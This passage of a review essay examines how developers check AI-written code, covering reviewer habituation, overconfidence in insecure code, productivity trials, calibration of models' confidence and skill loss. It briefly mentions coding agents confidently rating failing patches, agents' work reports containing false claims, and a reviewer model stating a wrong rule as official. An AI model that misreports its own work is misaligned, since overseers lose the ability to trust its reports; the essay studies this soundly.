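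Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. A researcher could test this by counting how many approved changes later had to be repaired or reversed. Each change would have to be tracked for the same length of time, because mistakes in recent changes have had less time to surface. If the share of approved changes that proved faulty rose as reviewers gained experience, while the agents' work got no worse, habit would be the better explanation for the rising approval.

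Other companies' records have the same gap. The trade publication LeadDev describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at a large, unnamed technology company. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked approval and 1.39 times as many comments. But Watanabe and colleagues found no significant difference between agents' and people's pull requests in how often they needed revision. More objections may mean that the code was worse or that reviewers were stricter with it. LeadDev blames the AI's lack of knowledge of the surrounding code. If so, many of the objections were justified, but the counts alone can't confirm this explanation.

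### Confidence and security

Developers can also misplace their trust while writing code, before review. In *Do users write more insecure code with AI assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough*, those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

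The experiment measured both what people believed about their code and how secure it was, so it bears directly on calibration. The group with more confidence in its code wrote less secure code. But the experiment didn't record which suggestions people accepted, so it can't show whether they accepted insecure suggestions more readily than secure ones or just failed to add protections that the assistant had left out. The study was also small, and the assistants it tested are now several generations old.

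Later research supports the general concern more than the specific finding. The 86 programmers' confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, but they did not write code, and there was no comparison group without AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* compares eight earlier studies, of which only Perry and colleagues' measured both the security of the code and people's confidence in it. Their result is therefore a reason to check security separately, but it is not an estimate of how overconfident users of current assistants are.

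### Misjudging the tool's effect on speed

A developer can be properly sceptical of individual suggestions and still misjudge how much the tool helps. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found this in a randomised trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

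Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time tasks took by an average of 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. It had actually increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. Most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time on reviewing and cleaning up. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how the AI affected the time tasks took.

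One reason may be that developers do each task only once, so someone who finishes in two hours with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the time seem shorter, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

The trial provides little evidence about whether the developers accepted the right code. It compared their beliefs about time savings with the time they took, and the finished pull requests were of similar quality in both conditions. It does show that developers can wrongly believe the tool is helping, even after many hours of use. This matters for checking because people who overestimate the time an assistant saves may rely on it for work they could do faster themselves.

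The slowdown itself, measured in the first trial, is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results don't rule out AI having no effect on either group's speed.

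METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. AI likely saves the most time for these people and tasks, so the estimates probably understate its benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers. And developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

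METR's follow-up concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. It doesn't show that developers have become better at judging AI's effect on their speed, because it reports no new comparison between their estimates and measured times.

Self-reported gains have kept growing. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. In March 2025, the developers in the trial were working more slowly with AI. Both results could be right, because the survey asked different people and asked about value, not time. But METR gives tentative reasons to think the estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between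 belief and measurement.

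## Can the model's own confidence show where to look?

Developers' trust is only loosely related to the quality of the code, partly because nothing on the screen distinguishes wrong code from right. The model's own confidence might help tell them apart. The model computes a probability for each piece of text it writes, and a user can also ask it how likely its code is to be correct. If faulty code tended to get low probabilities, a developer with half an hour for checking could spend it on the suggestions most likely to be wrong.

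### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The token probability is the probability it gave the token that ended up in the code. Only some providers return these probabilities with the code.

Rating a whole suggestion requires combining its token probabilities. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tried both averaging and multiplying them. The two results can be very different. If a suggestion has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the average is 0.95 and the product is 0.36, and the product keeps falling as the code gets longer.

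To get a model's stated confidence, the user or a tool makes a second request, showing the model the task and the code and asking for the probability that the code is correct. In a variant, the model answers "true" or "false", and the tool takes the token probability of "true". Asking for a number works with any model, but the number is also generated text, and the model may produce it the same way it produces a reassuring explanation.

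### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the suggestions it rates at 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those it rates at 0.6, and so on. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the suggestions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that is correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

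ECE = Σ (suggestions in bin ÷ all suggestions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model rates 100 suggestions at 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the suggestions, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Of these 200 suggestions, 130 (65%) are correct. A model that gave each one a confidence of 0.65 would have an ECE of zero, but its ratings would not help the developer decide which suggestions to check first. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always reports its overall success rate.

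So the ranking matters too. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct suggestion has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares three ways of rating 200 suggestions, 70 of them wrong.

| Illustrative ratings | ECE | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 100 lowest-rated |
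|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (70 of 100 correct) or 0.6 (60 of 100 correct) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 40 of 70 |
| Always 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 35 of 70, on average |
| 0.95 (95 of 100 correct) or 0.85 (35 of 100 correct) | 0.25 | 0.83 | 65 of 70 |

The ratings with the worst calibration are the most useful for deciding where to look. They are also easy to correct, because a team that has kept records can learn to treat a rating of 0.85 as 0.35. Platt scaling makes this correction with a curve fitted to past results. It normally keeps the suggestions in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

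This also happens with real models. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small open models as agents on short programming tasks. On the Python tasks, the rescaled token probabilities of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict success from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a token. The classifier had a worse ECE of 0.040 but a better AUROC of 0.784. Building such a classifier requires access to the model's internals and a record of which earlier runs succeeded, so ordinary users of a commercial assistant can't do it.

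### Early code models

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all long out of date, on completing a line of code, writing a function and repairing a small bug. Codex was well calibrated at predicting whether the next token matched the original code, which is close to what it was trained to do. But among thousands of whole-line completions, only 52% of those with an average token probability above 0.9 passed the project's tests.

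Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but some of this improvement doesn't help tell correct code from wrong code. When a confidence measure is unrelated to correctness, the scaling moves every rating to the overall success rate, as in the second row of the table. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". To detect it, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct code and 0 for wrong code). They compared it with the score from always giving the overall success rate. The resulting skill score is 0 if the model's ratings are only as good as that constant rating and 1 if they are perfect.

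For line completion, rescaled token probabilities had skill scores between 0.07 and 0.09, and all three models' stated confidence scored 0. For comparison, the German weather service considers 0.05 the minimum for a good forecast. Adding similar examples to the request raised the score of GPT-3.5's judgement of its own completions to 0.15.

The corrections didn't carry over well between kinds of work. A scaling fitted to line completions and applied to whole functions raised the ECE from 0.08 to 0.54. A team would therefore need results from its own kind of task, and Spiess and colleagues found that the scaling could need more than 64 of them before it helped.

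### High confidence in insecure code

A good warning would help most with security, because a quick run almost never exposes a vulnerability. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write Python for 100 tasks, each designed to invite a particular vulnerability. For each task, each model wrote 20 versions at each of six randomness settings, for a total of 36,000 pieces of code. The researchers counted code as secure if it passed the functional tests and withstood the benchmark's attacks. They then asked each model how confident it was that its code was secure.

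| Stated confidence in security | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that was secure | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| ECE | 0.463 | 0.254 | 0.414 |
| Code rated 0.8 or higher but not secure, as a share of all code | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| ECE for working code only | 0.294 | 0.153 | 0.286 |
| Code that did not work | 64.4% | 45.8% | 86.0% |

The percentages in the third row are shares of all the code, so they understate the danger of relying on a high rating. At least 71% of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated code was not secure, even assuming that every secure piece also received 0.8 or higher (33.9 out of 33.9 + 14.0). The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen.

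However, the researchers counted code that didn't work as "not secure", even though they asked the model to rate the code on the assumption that it passed its functional tests. Part of the measured overconfidence therefore comes from this scoring. The figures for working code are a fairer comparison, and they still show considerable error.

Siddiq and colleagues present this filter as the most effective correction they tried. Running the functional tests before asking about security reduced the ECE by 31% to 39%, but it meant discarding 46% to 86% of the code. A developer would have to fix or discard code that fails its tests anyway.

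Other ways of measuring confidence were less useful than they looked. Token probabilities, available for two of the models, had an ECE of about 0.8 because they were high for nearly all the code, secure or not. Another measure had an ECE of almost zero, but the researchers calculated it from the share of the 20 versions that passed the security tests. Anyone who can run those tests doesn't need this measure, which also gives all 20 versions the same rating.

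Asking the model to list possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence had mixed results. For GPT-4o-mini, it increased the ECE from 0.46 to 0.55 at the least random setting but reduced it to below 0.1 at more random ones. Even so, the Brier score at the most random setting was about 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 the model would have scored by always reporting its overall rate of secure code.

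The researchers also had each model repair the code it had given low confidence ratings. The repairs made at most 2.4% of that code secure, and for two of the models they broke about 70% of the code that had worked before. A low rating may point to risky code even if the model can't fix it.

The problem was worse in real projects, where the models had to fix known vulnerabilities. Code rated 0.8 or higher but not secure made up 70% to 83% of the total. (For the self-contained tasks, the paper gives 9% to 17% in this comparison but elsewhere gives the higher figures shown in the table, so the size of the increase is uncertain.) Many of the fixes didn't build. Among those that did, the ECE was still about 0.5.

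GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are well behind today's leading models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. A model can also improve at writing secure code without improving at judging which of its code is secure.

### Coding agents

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial changes to real software projects. One agent wrote a patch for each task, and other agents running the same model estimated its chance of success. Some made their estimate before work began, from the task and the original code, and others made it from the finished patch. They could read files but not run the tests.

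| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before work began | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs in the patch | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high, and they barely separated good patches from bad ones. Seeing the patch didn't help, and all three models ranked the tasks slightly better before it was written, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimate before the patch was 45% because the agent doubted that anyone could identify the right setting without outside documentation. An agent that read the patch found its logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues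 suggest that a plausible patch anchors the estimate. Models that wrote tests while looking at buggy code had a similar weakness.

Asking the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered the average estimate for every model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so the ranking was no better, and Platt scaling would have corrected the average more cheaply. For the other two, estimates fell more for patches that failed, which is what a useful check would do, but again the sample was too small to be sure. In one case, the agent that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the field the patch had added. It gave the patch 25%, compared with 85% from the ordinary review, and the patch did fail. A bug search gives a developer something specific to confirm, which a percentage alone does not, but it raised the cost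 per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

A developer may also want to know where in a long run the agent went wrong. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that a single final score can't show this. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, but confidence usually fell as the work went on, by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

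Looking for agreement across several runs of an agent can also mislead. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran each model five times on each task and describes cases where the agent returned the same wrong patch every time. Different models can agree on a wrong estimate too. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work began, whether a task would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

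These models are also no longer the newest. GPT-6 Astra did much better at finding false claims in agents' work reports, as described earlier, but it compared the reports with logs of the agents' actions. An agent rating its own patch without running anything has less to compare it with.

### Highlighting doubtful code

An assistant can also mark individual tokens, much as a word processor underlines spelling mistakes. Whether this helps depends on what the marks measure. Take a loop that should add up a month's sales:

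```python
for day in range(1, days_in_month):
    subtotal += sales[day]
```

Python's `range` stops before its second number, so the loop leaves out the last day. The code needs `+ 1` after `days_in_month`, but a model may well give a high probability to closing the bracket there instead, because so much code looks like that. It may give `subtotal` a low probability because `total` or `revenue` would do as well. Highlighting low-probability tokens would then mark the harmless name and miss the error.

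Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this kind of highlighting with one based on how likely a programmer is to edit each token. To estimate that likelihood, they had nine people correct Codex's code for a few small programming exercises, six to each exercise. The edit-based display marked any token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the token-probability threshold so that both displays marked about the same amount of code.

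Thirty programmers at a large technology company then did three of the exercises, one without highlights and one with each display. The researchers randomised the order and the pairing of exercises with displays, and allowed ten minutes for each exercise.

| | No highlights | Token probability | Likelihood of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
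| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with those based on token probability. The difference in speed between edit-based highlights and no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that either display led to more correct code. The time limit cut off many attempts, which makes the times and test results harder to interpret.

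The programmers were selective about which highlights they acted on. They changed or removed 65% of the tokens marked by the edit-based display, compared with 47% of the same tokens when they were unmarked. For tokens marked for low probability, the figures were 26% with the marks and 23% without. One participant ignored the low-probability marks as noise, and another said they were on code that was already right.

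The edit-based display was based on corrections people had already made to the same code, a large advantage that a real assistant would lack. A commercial version would have to predict edits to new code from records of past edits. It would learn which mistakes programmers notice, so it could miss the ones they usually overlook.

A display that marks one error could easily lead people to assume that the rest of the code is fine. In an exercise on converting numbers to base 7, the edit-based display marked only an unnecessary "0". Deleting it was enough to pass the tests provided but left an error in a rare case. Three of the nine people with this display missed that error, about the same proportion as with the other displays, but they submitted their code sooner. The numbers are too small to show that the highlight caused them to stop looking.

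### Wording and length

Most users never see a confidence score, so they judge how sure the model is from how it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with general-knowledge questions, not code. In the study, 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, while the models' own token-based confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. The token-based confidence contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

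The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation of a function may reassure developers in the same way, though the study doesn't show this. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, scientists who were more confident in the tool were also more confident in their own checking.

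When Steyvers and colleagues considered only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. But matching the wording to the model's confidence is only as useful as that confidence is accurate. With a coding agent whose AUROC is 0.55, hedged wording would mostly point people to the wrong places to check. The matched wording also didn't improve participants' own answers. They could better tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but most lacked the knowledge to correct them.

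### Using confidence to order the checks

In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a model's confidence could help to estimate *p*, the chance that the code is wrong. It doesn't measure *L*, the loss from an undetected error, so a developer shouldn't automatically check the lowest-rated code first. Suppose the ratings are well calibrated. A billing change rated 0.95, where an error would waste 200 hours, has an expected loss of 10 hours (0.05 × 200). An internal script rated 0.6, where an error would waste 5 hours, has an expected loss of 2 hours (0.4 × 5), so the developer should check the billing change first.

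A high confidence rating doesn't justify skipping the check entirely, because the rating comes from the same model as the code and isn't independent evidence. The reviewer model that stated the swapped fuel reserves as the official rule would presumably have rated the faulty function highly. Someone who checks the lowest-rated code first would reach errors of this kind last.

A team that uses such a list should therefore also check a random sample of the highly rated changes against a specification or another outside source. Those checks can catch errors that the ranking misses, and they measure how often highly rated code is wrong. Without them, the team wouldn't notice if the ratings became less reliable, for instance after the vendor replaced the model.

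## Does using an assistant weaken the ability to check it?

Sampling highly rated changes helps only if the person checking them can find what is wrong. Programmers have mostly learned to do that by writing and debugging code themselves, which is the work they now give to assistants. An assistant could weaken this ability in three ways. People may never learn a skill, may lose one they had, or may know a particular code base less well because they didn't write it.

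Poor debugging skill and unfamiliarity with a particular program can occur separately, and the evidence for each differs. An engineer with twenty years' experience may debug as well as ever but not know how a billing module that an agent wrote last week rounds its totals. A beginner may remember every line of a small program but be unable to say why it fails.

| What may happen | What would show it | Evidence so far |
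|---|---|---|
| People fail to acquire a skill | Those who learn with an assistant do worse without it than those who learned unaided | Short randomised experiments, and one study of practice records over several years |
| People lose a skill they had | The same people's unaided work gets worse over time | Developers' own accounts, and a disputed study of doctors |
| People lose touch with a code base | They understand code an assistant helped to write less well than code they wrote | Two small experiments on short programs |

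### Learning a library with and without an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The researchers randomly gave 26 of them a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. All 52 had instructions and web search.

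The programmers had 35 minutes to write two things: a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had asked them to work as fast as they could.

The group with AI averaged about 50%, against 65% for the group without it (p = 0.010). The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, which is about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). The paper calls the difference 17%, and the summary by Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, gives the average without AI as 67% in its text and about 65% in its chart. Only 65% fits a gap of 4.15 points.

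The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. People took about 23 minutes with it and 25 without (p = 0.391). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. The group without AI scored higher on the quiz even though some of its members had not completed the work it covered.

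The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. If the pattern holds up, it is a problem for checking, because reviewers most need debugging skill when code looks fine but doesn't work.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Results in the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the group's members into six patterns of AI use.

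| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
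| Repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, scores averaged 69% for the 12 people in the top three patterns, slightly more than for the group without AI, and 33% for the other 12. Asking for explanations may remove the harm, but these averages don't establish that.

The data can't show that the way participants used the assistant caused their quiz scores. The groups had between two and seven people, and the 86% is the average of two people's scores. Participants also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood concurrent programming would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. The researchers labelled the patterns high-scoring or low-scoring after seeing the scores, so a new sample might show a smaller difference. Anthropic's summary says that this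 part of the study does not establish cause.

Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it looks unpromising as a remedy. People who typed it took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different from those of people who pasted it. This comparison wasn't randomised either.

### What people may learn from errors

Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned to debug by running into errors and resolving them. The median number of errors was three without AI and one with it. Of the 12 people who completed both tasks without an error, only two had worked without AI.

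Many errors are just typing mistakes and teach little. Others involve the ideas behind the library, as in this example:

```python
async def main():
    trio.sleep(1)
    print("One second has passed")
```

In a Python program, `trio.sleep(1)` causes a pause only if it is written as `await trio.sleep(1)`. Without `await`, the program continues immediately, and Python warns that the pause was "never awaited". A programmer who has had to work out this warning will probably spot a missing `await` in somebody else's code. A programmer whose assistant has always supplied `await` has had no reason to find out what it does.

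Some patterns of use fit this explanation. People who asked the assistant only about concepts met many errors, resolved them alone and scored 65%, while those who kept asking it to fix their errors scored 24%. But the two highest scorers had the assistant write their code and then asked questions about it, which may teach much the same thing as resolving errors. The researchers also didn't control which errors each person met. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same faulty program and letting an assistant repair it for half of them.

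### Does the gap last?

A quiz taken minutes after the work may measure what people remember, not what they have learned. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 59 undergraduates three short exercises in the programming language C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and tested them twice on the work. They analysed results from 55 students. Those with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69% for those with web search. But they did worse on ten questions about the work, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later.

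The gap therefore lasted two days. The questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions, so some of the gap may come from not knowing the submitted code rather than from weaker skill. Results on retention also conflict. Bergh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI made no significant difference to what beginners learning Python retained, either immediately or a week later.

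*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't record who used AI, so Yao inferred it from a "signature" in the practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

After ChatGPT's release, users with a stronger signature improved more slowly. A signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. This association held among users who were not on the entry lists of two elite contests that prohibit AI, but it was smaller and not statistically significant among users who were. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, a shift towards the signature was associated with higher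 team scores, though that result was borderline (p = 0.055).

Yao interprets this as a difference between people who let AI replace their practice and people who practise with its help. The signature doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because a careful programmer who thinks before submitting would leave a similar record. Its rise also didn't coincide closely with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. And Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so the ratings may reflect some AI help. Even if Yao's interpretation is right, the study shows only slower learning, and the association is modest.

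### Losing touch with the code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closest to measuring the ability to check code. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third method, they only read the description. The researchers then planted bugs in all three methods, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. The participants did not know beforehand that they would be asked to do this.

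| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the assistant | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Share of found bugs credited to memory of the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |

The participants missed 11.5% of the bugs in their own code and 20% in code they had produced with the assistant. The times are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks and people, and all the differences between the three conditions were significant. The comparison with unseen code is slightly uneven because that code contained five bugs and the code in the other two conditions contained four.

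The assistant saved about ten minutes overall. Programming took an average of 14 and a half minutes with it and almost 25 without, while the search for bugs took only half a minute longer. The missed bugs could cancel that saving. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that a change has a 5% chance of being wrong and that an undetected error loses 20 hours. Finding 80% of errors with the assistant, instead of 88.5% without it, then adds about five minutes of expected loss per change (0.05 × 0.085 × 20 hours), which is less than the time saved. The assistant stops saving time overall if an undetected error loses more than about 38 hours. This assumes that generated code is wrong no more often than handwritten code.

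People who relied more heavily on the assistant, with more generated lines in their final code and more of the task description copied into their requests, tended to take longer to find each bug. Participants did not make up for knowing the code less well by testing it more, as screen recordings showed about the same checks in both conditions. Ten people admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described this as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self.

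The methods were short, and people searched them within the same session. A developer returning after six months may have forgotten handwritten code too, so the advantage of having written it could fade. But several participants expected the difference to grow with larger programs. Oertel and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have measured memory as much as understanding.

Coding agents leave people even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The researchers chose the chatbot over a ban on AI because participants often ignore such bans. In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people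 who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

The students with the agent produced more accurate pages in less time, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code (d > 0.80, p < 0.002). The questions covered which elements the code contained, what a piece of it was for and what would happen if it changed. All the students then had to extend their page using only the restricted chatbot, for instance by adding a reset button. The agent group did only slightly better on this task, despite starting with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse.

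Reviewing the agent's edits seemed to help only partly. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by typing the next request averaged 62%. The seven had started with better knowledge of web programming than the six, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. "I didn't have to think at all," one student said of working with the agent.

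Both experiments tested people on code they had at least asked for. A reviewer who receives an agent's pull request from a colleague is more like the participants who had never seen the code and who missed a third of the bugs.

### Losing a skill one already had

To show that assistants erode existing skill, a researcher would have to test the same experienced developers without AI more than once, and compare those who used assistants heavily with those who didn't. No published study seems to have done this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews evidence of skill loss across several professions, found only industry usage data and self-reports for software engineering. Such a study is also becoming harder to run. METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI even for single tasks.

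The review's main example from outside programming is colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which experienced doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics pointed out that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The study covered only 19 doctors, and other measures, such as the number of growths found per procedure, did not fall significantly. The study is a reason to look for the same effect in programming, but it doesn't show that it exists there.

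Developers report that they get less practice writing code. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. Most participants (82%) said they spent less time writing code when using an assistant. Over the six months, their work shifted modestly from creating code towards verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output.

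Less practice could reduce skill, but the survey didn't test whether it had. It asked about effects on skill development, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Both survey rounds took place before agents wrote much of the code in many companies, so practice may have fallen further since.

Other developers say that skills are declining. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a commenter who described a catch-22 in which using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but people become experienced by working without AI doing everything for them. This worry is as much about how beginners learn as about skills declining, and people who post about a problem may not be typical. For now, the claim that experienced developers are losing skills rests on such accounts.

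### How the effects could reinforce one another

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a causal theory from practitioners' opinions. They randomly sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the arguments, and worked out by hand how the arguments connect.

The theory links all three kinds of loss. Assistants produce more code than people can review carefully, so reviews become shallower. Reviewers then learn less from what they read and understand less of the code base. They also spend less time programming, which weakens the coding skill that reviewing depends on. Their reduced understanding and weaker skill make the next review even shallower.

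In theory, using an assistant could also strengthen the ability to check it. Some practitioners think that reading AI-generated code carefully trains people to notice subtle bugs, and that AI tools can make a reviewer more capable. The overall effect would depend on how a team organises its reviews.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a theory for others to test. Their sources show what people who write about code review believe, and many of those people may be repeating the same few ideas. Even the first step in the loop is uncertain. In Agarwal and colleagues' own analysis of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the 14% typical of human-written ones by early 2026. This conflicts with the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, although some of the recorded reviews may have been shallow.

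### Do programmers still need these skills?

If assistants do the coding, programmers may have little use for what they fail to learn. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), based on engineers' own reports, suggests that engineers are getting better at designing software and directing agents instead of learning new technologies. According to the study, reading code may also be becoming less relevant, but researchers have yet to work out what engineers need to know. For example, engineers reported breaking problems into parts less often, and nobody knows whether that skill matters for directing an agent.

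This reply partly applies to the Trio experiment. Participants answered the quiz from memory, whereas a developer at work can open the documentation, as the novice could with the fuel rule. The gap might shrink if participants could do the same. Shen and Tamkin accepted part of this argument and left out questions on writing code, because a search or an AI query easily corrects syntax errors.

The argument is weaker for debugging and for knowing how a particular program works. Someone who directs agents still has to decide whether the result is right. If they hand that decision to another model, it may make the same mistakes as the first, and documentation helps only someone who suspects they need to look something up.

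The students who built the web page also show why a shortage of older skills could go unnoticed. Balepur and colleagues tested the students' knowledge of web programming beforehand. Among those who used the agent, students who knew more understood their code better, but there was no detectable difference in how well their finished pages worked. A manager who looked only at the pages couldn't have told which students were able to check them.

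## What training builds or preserves the ability to check?

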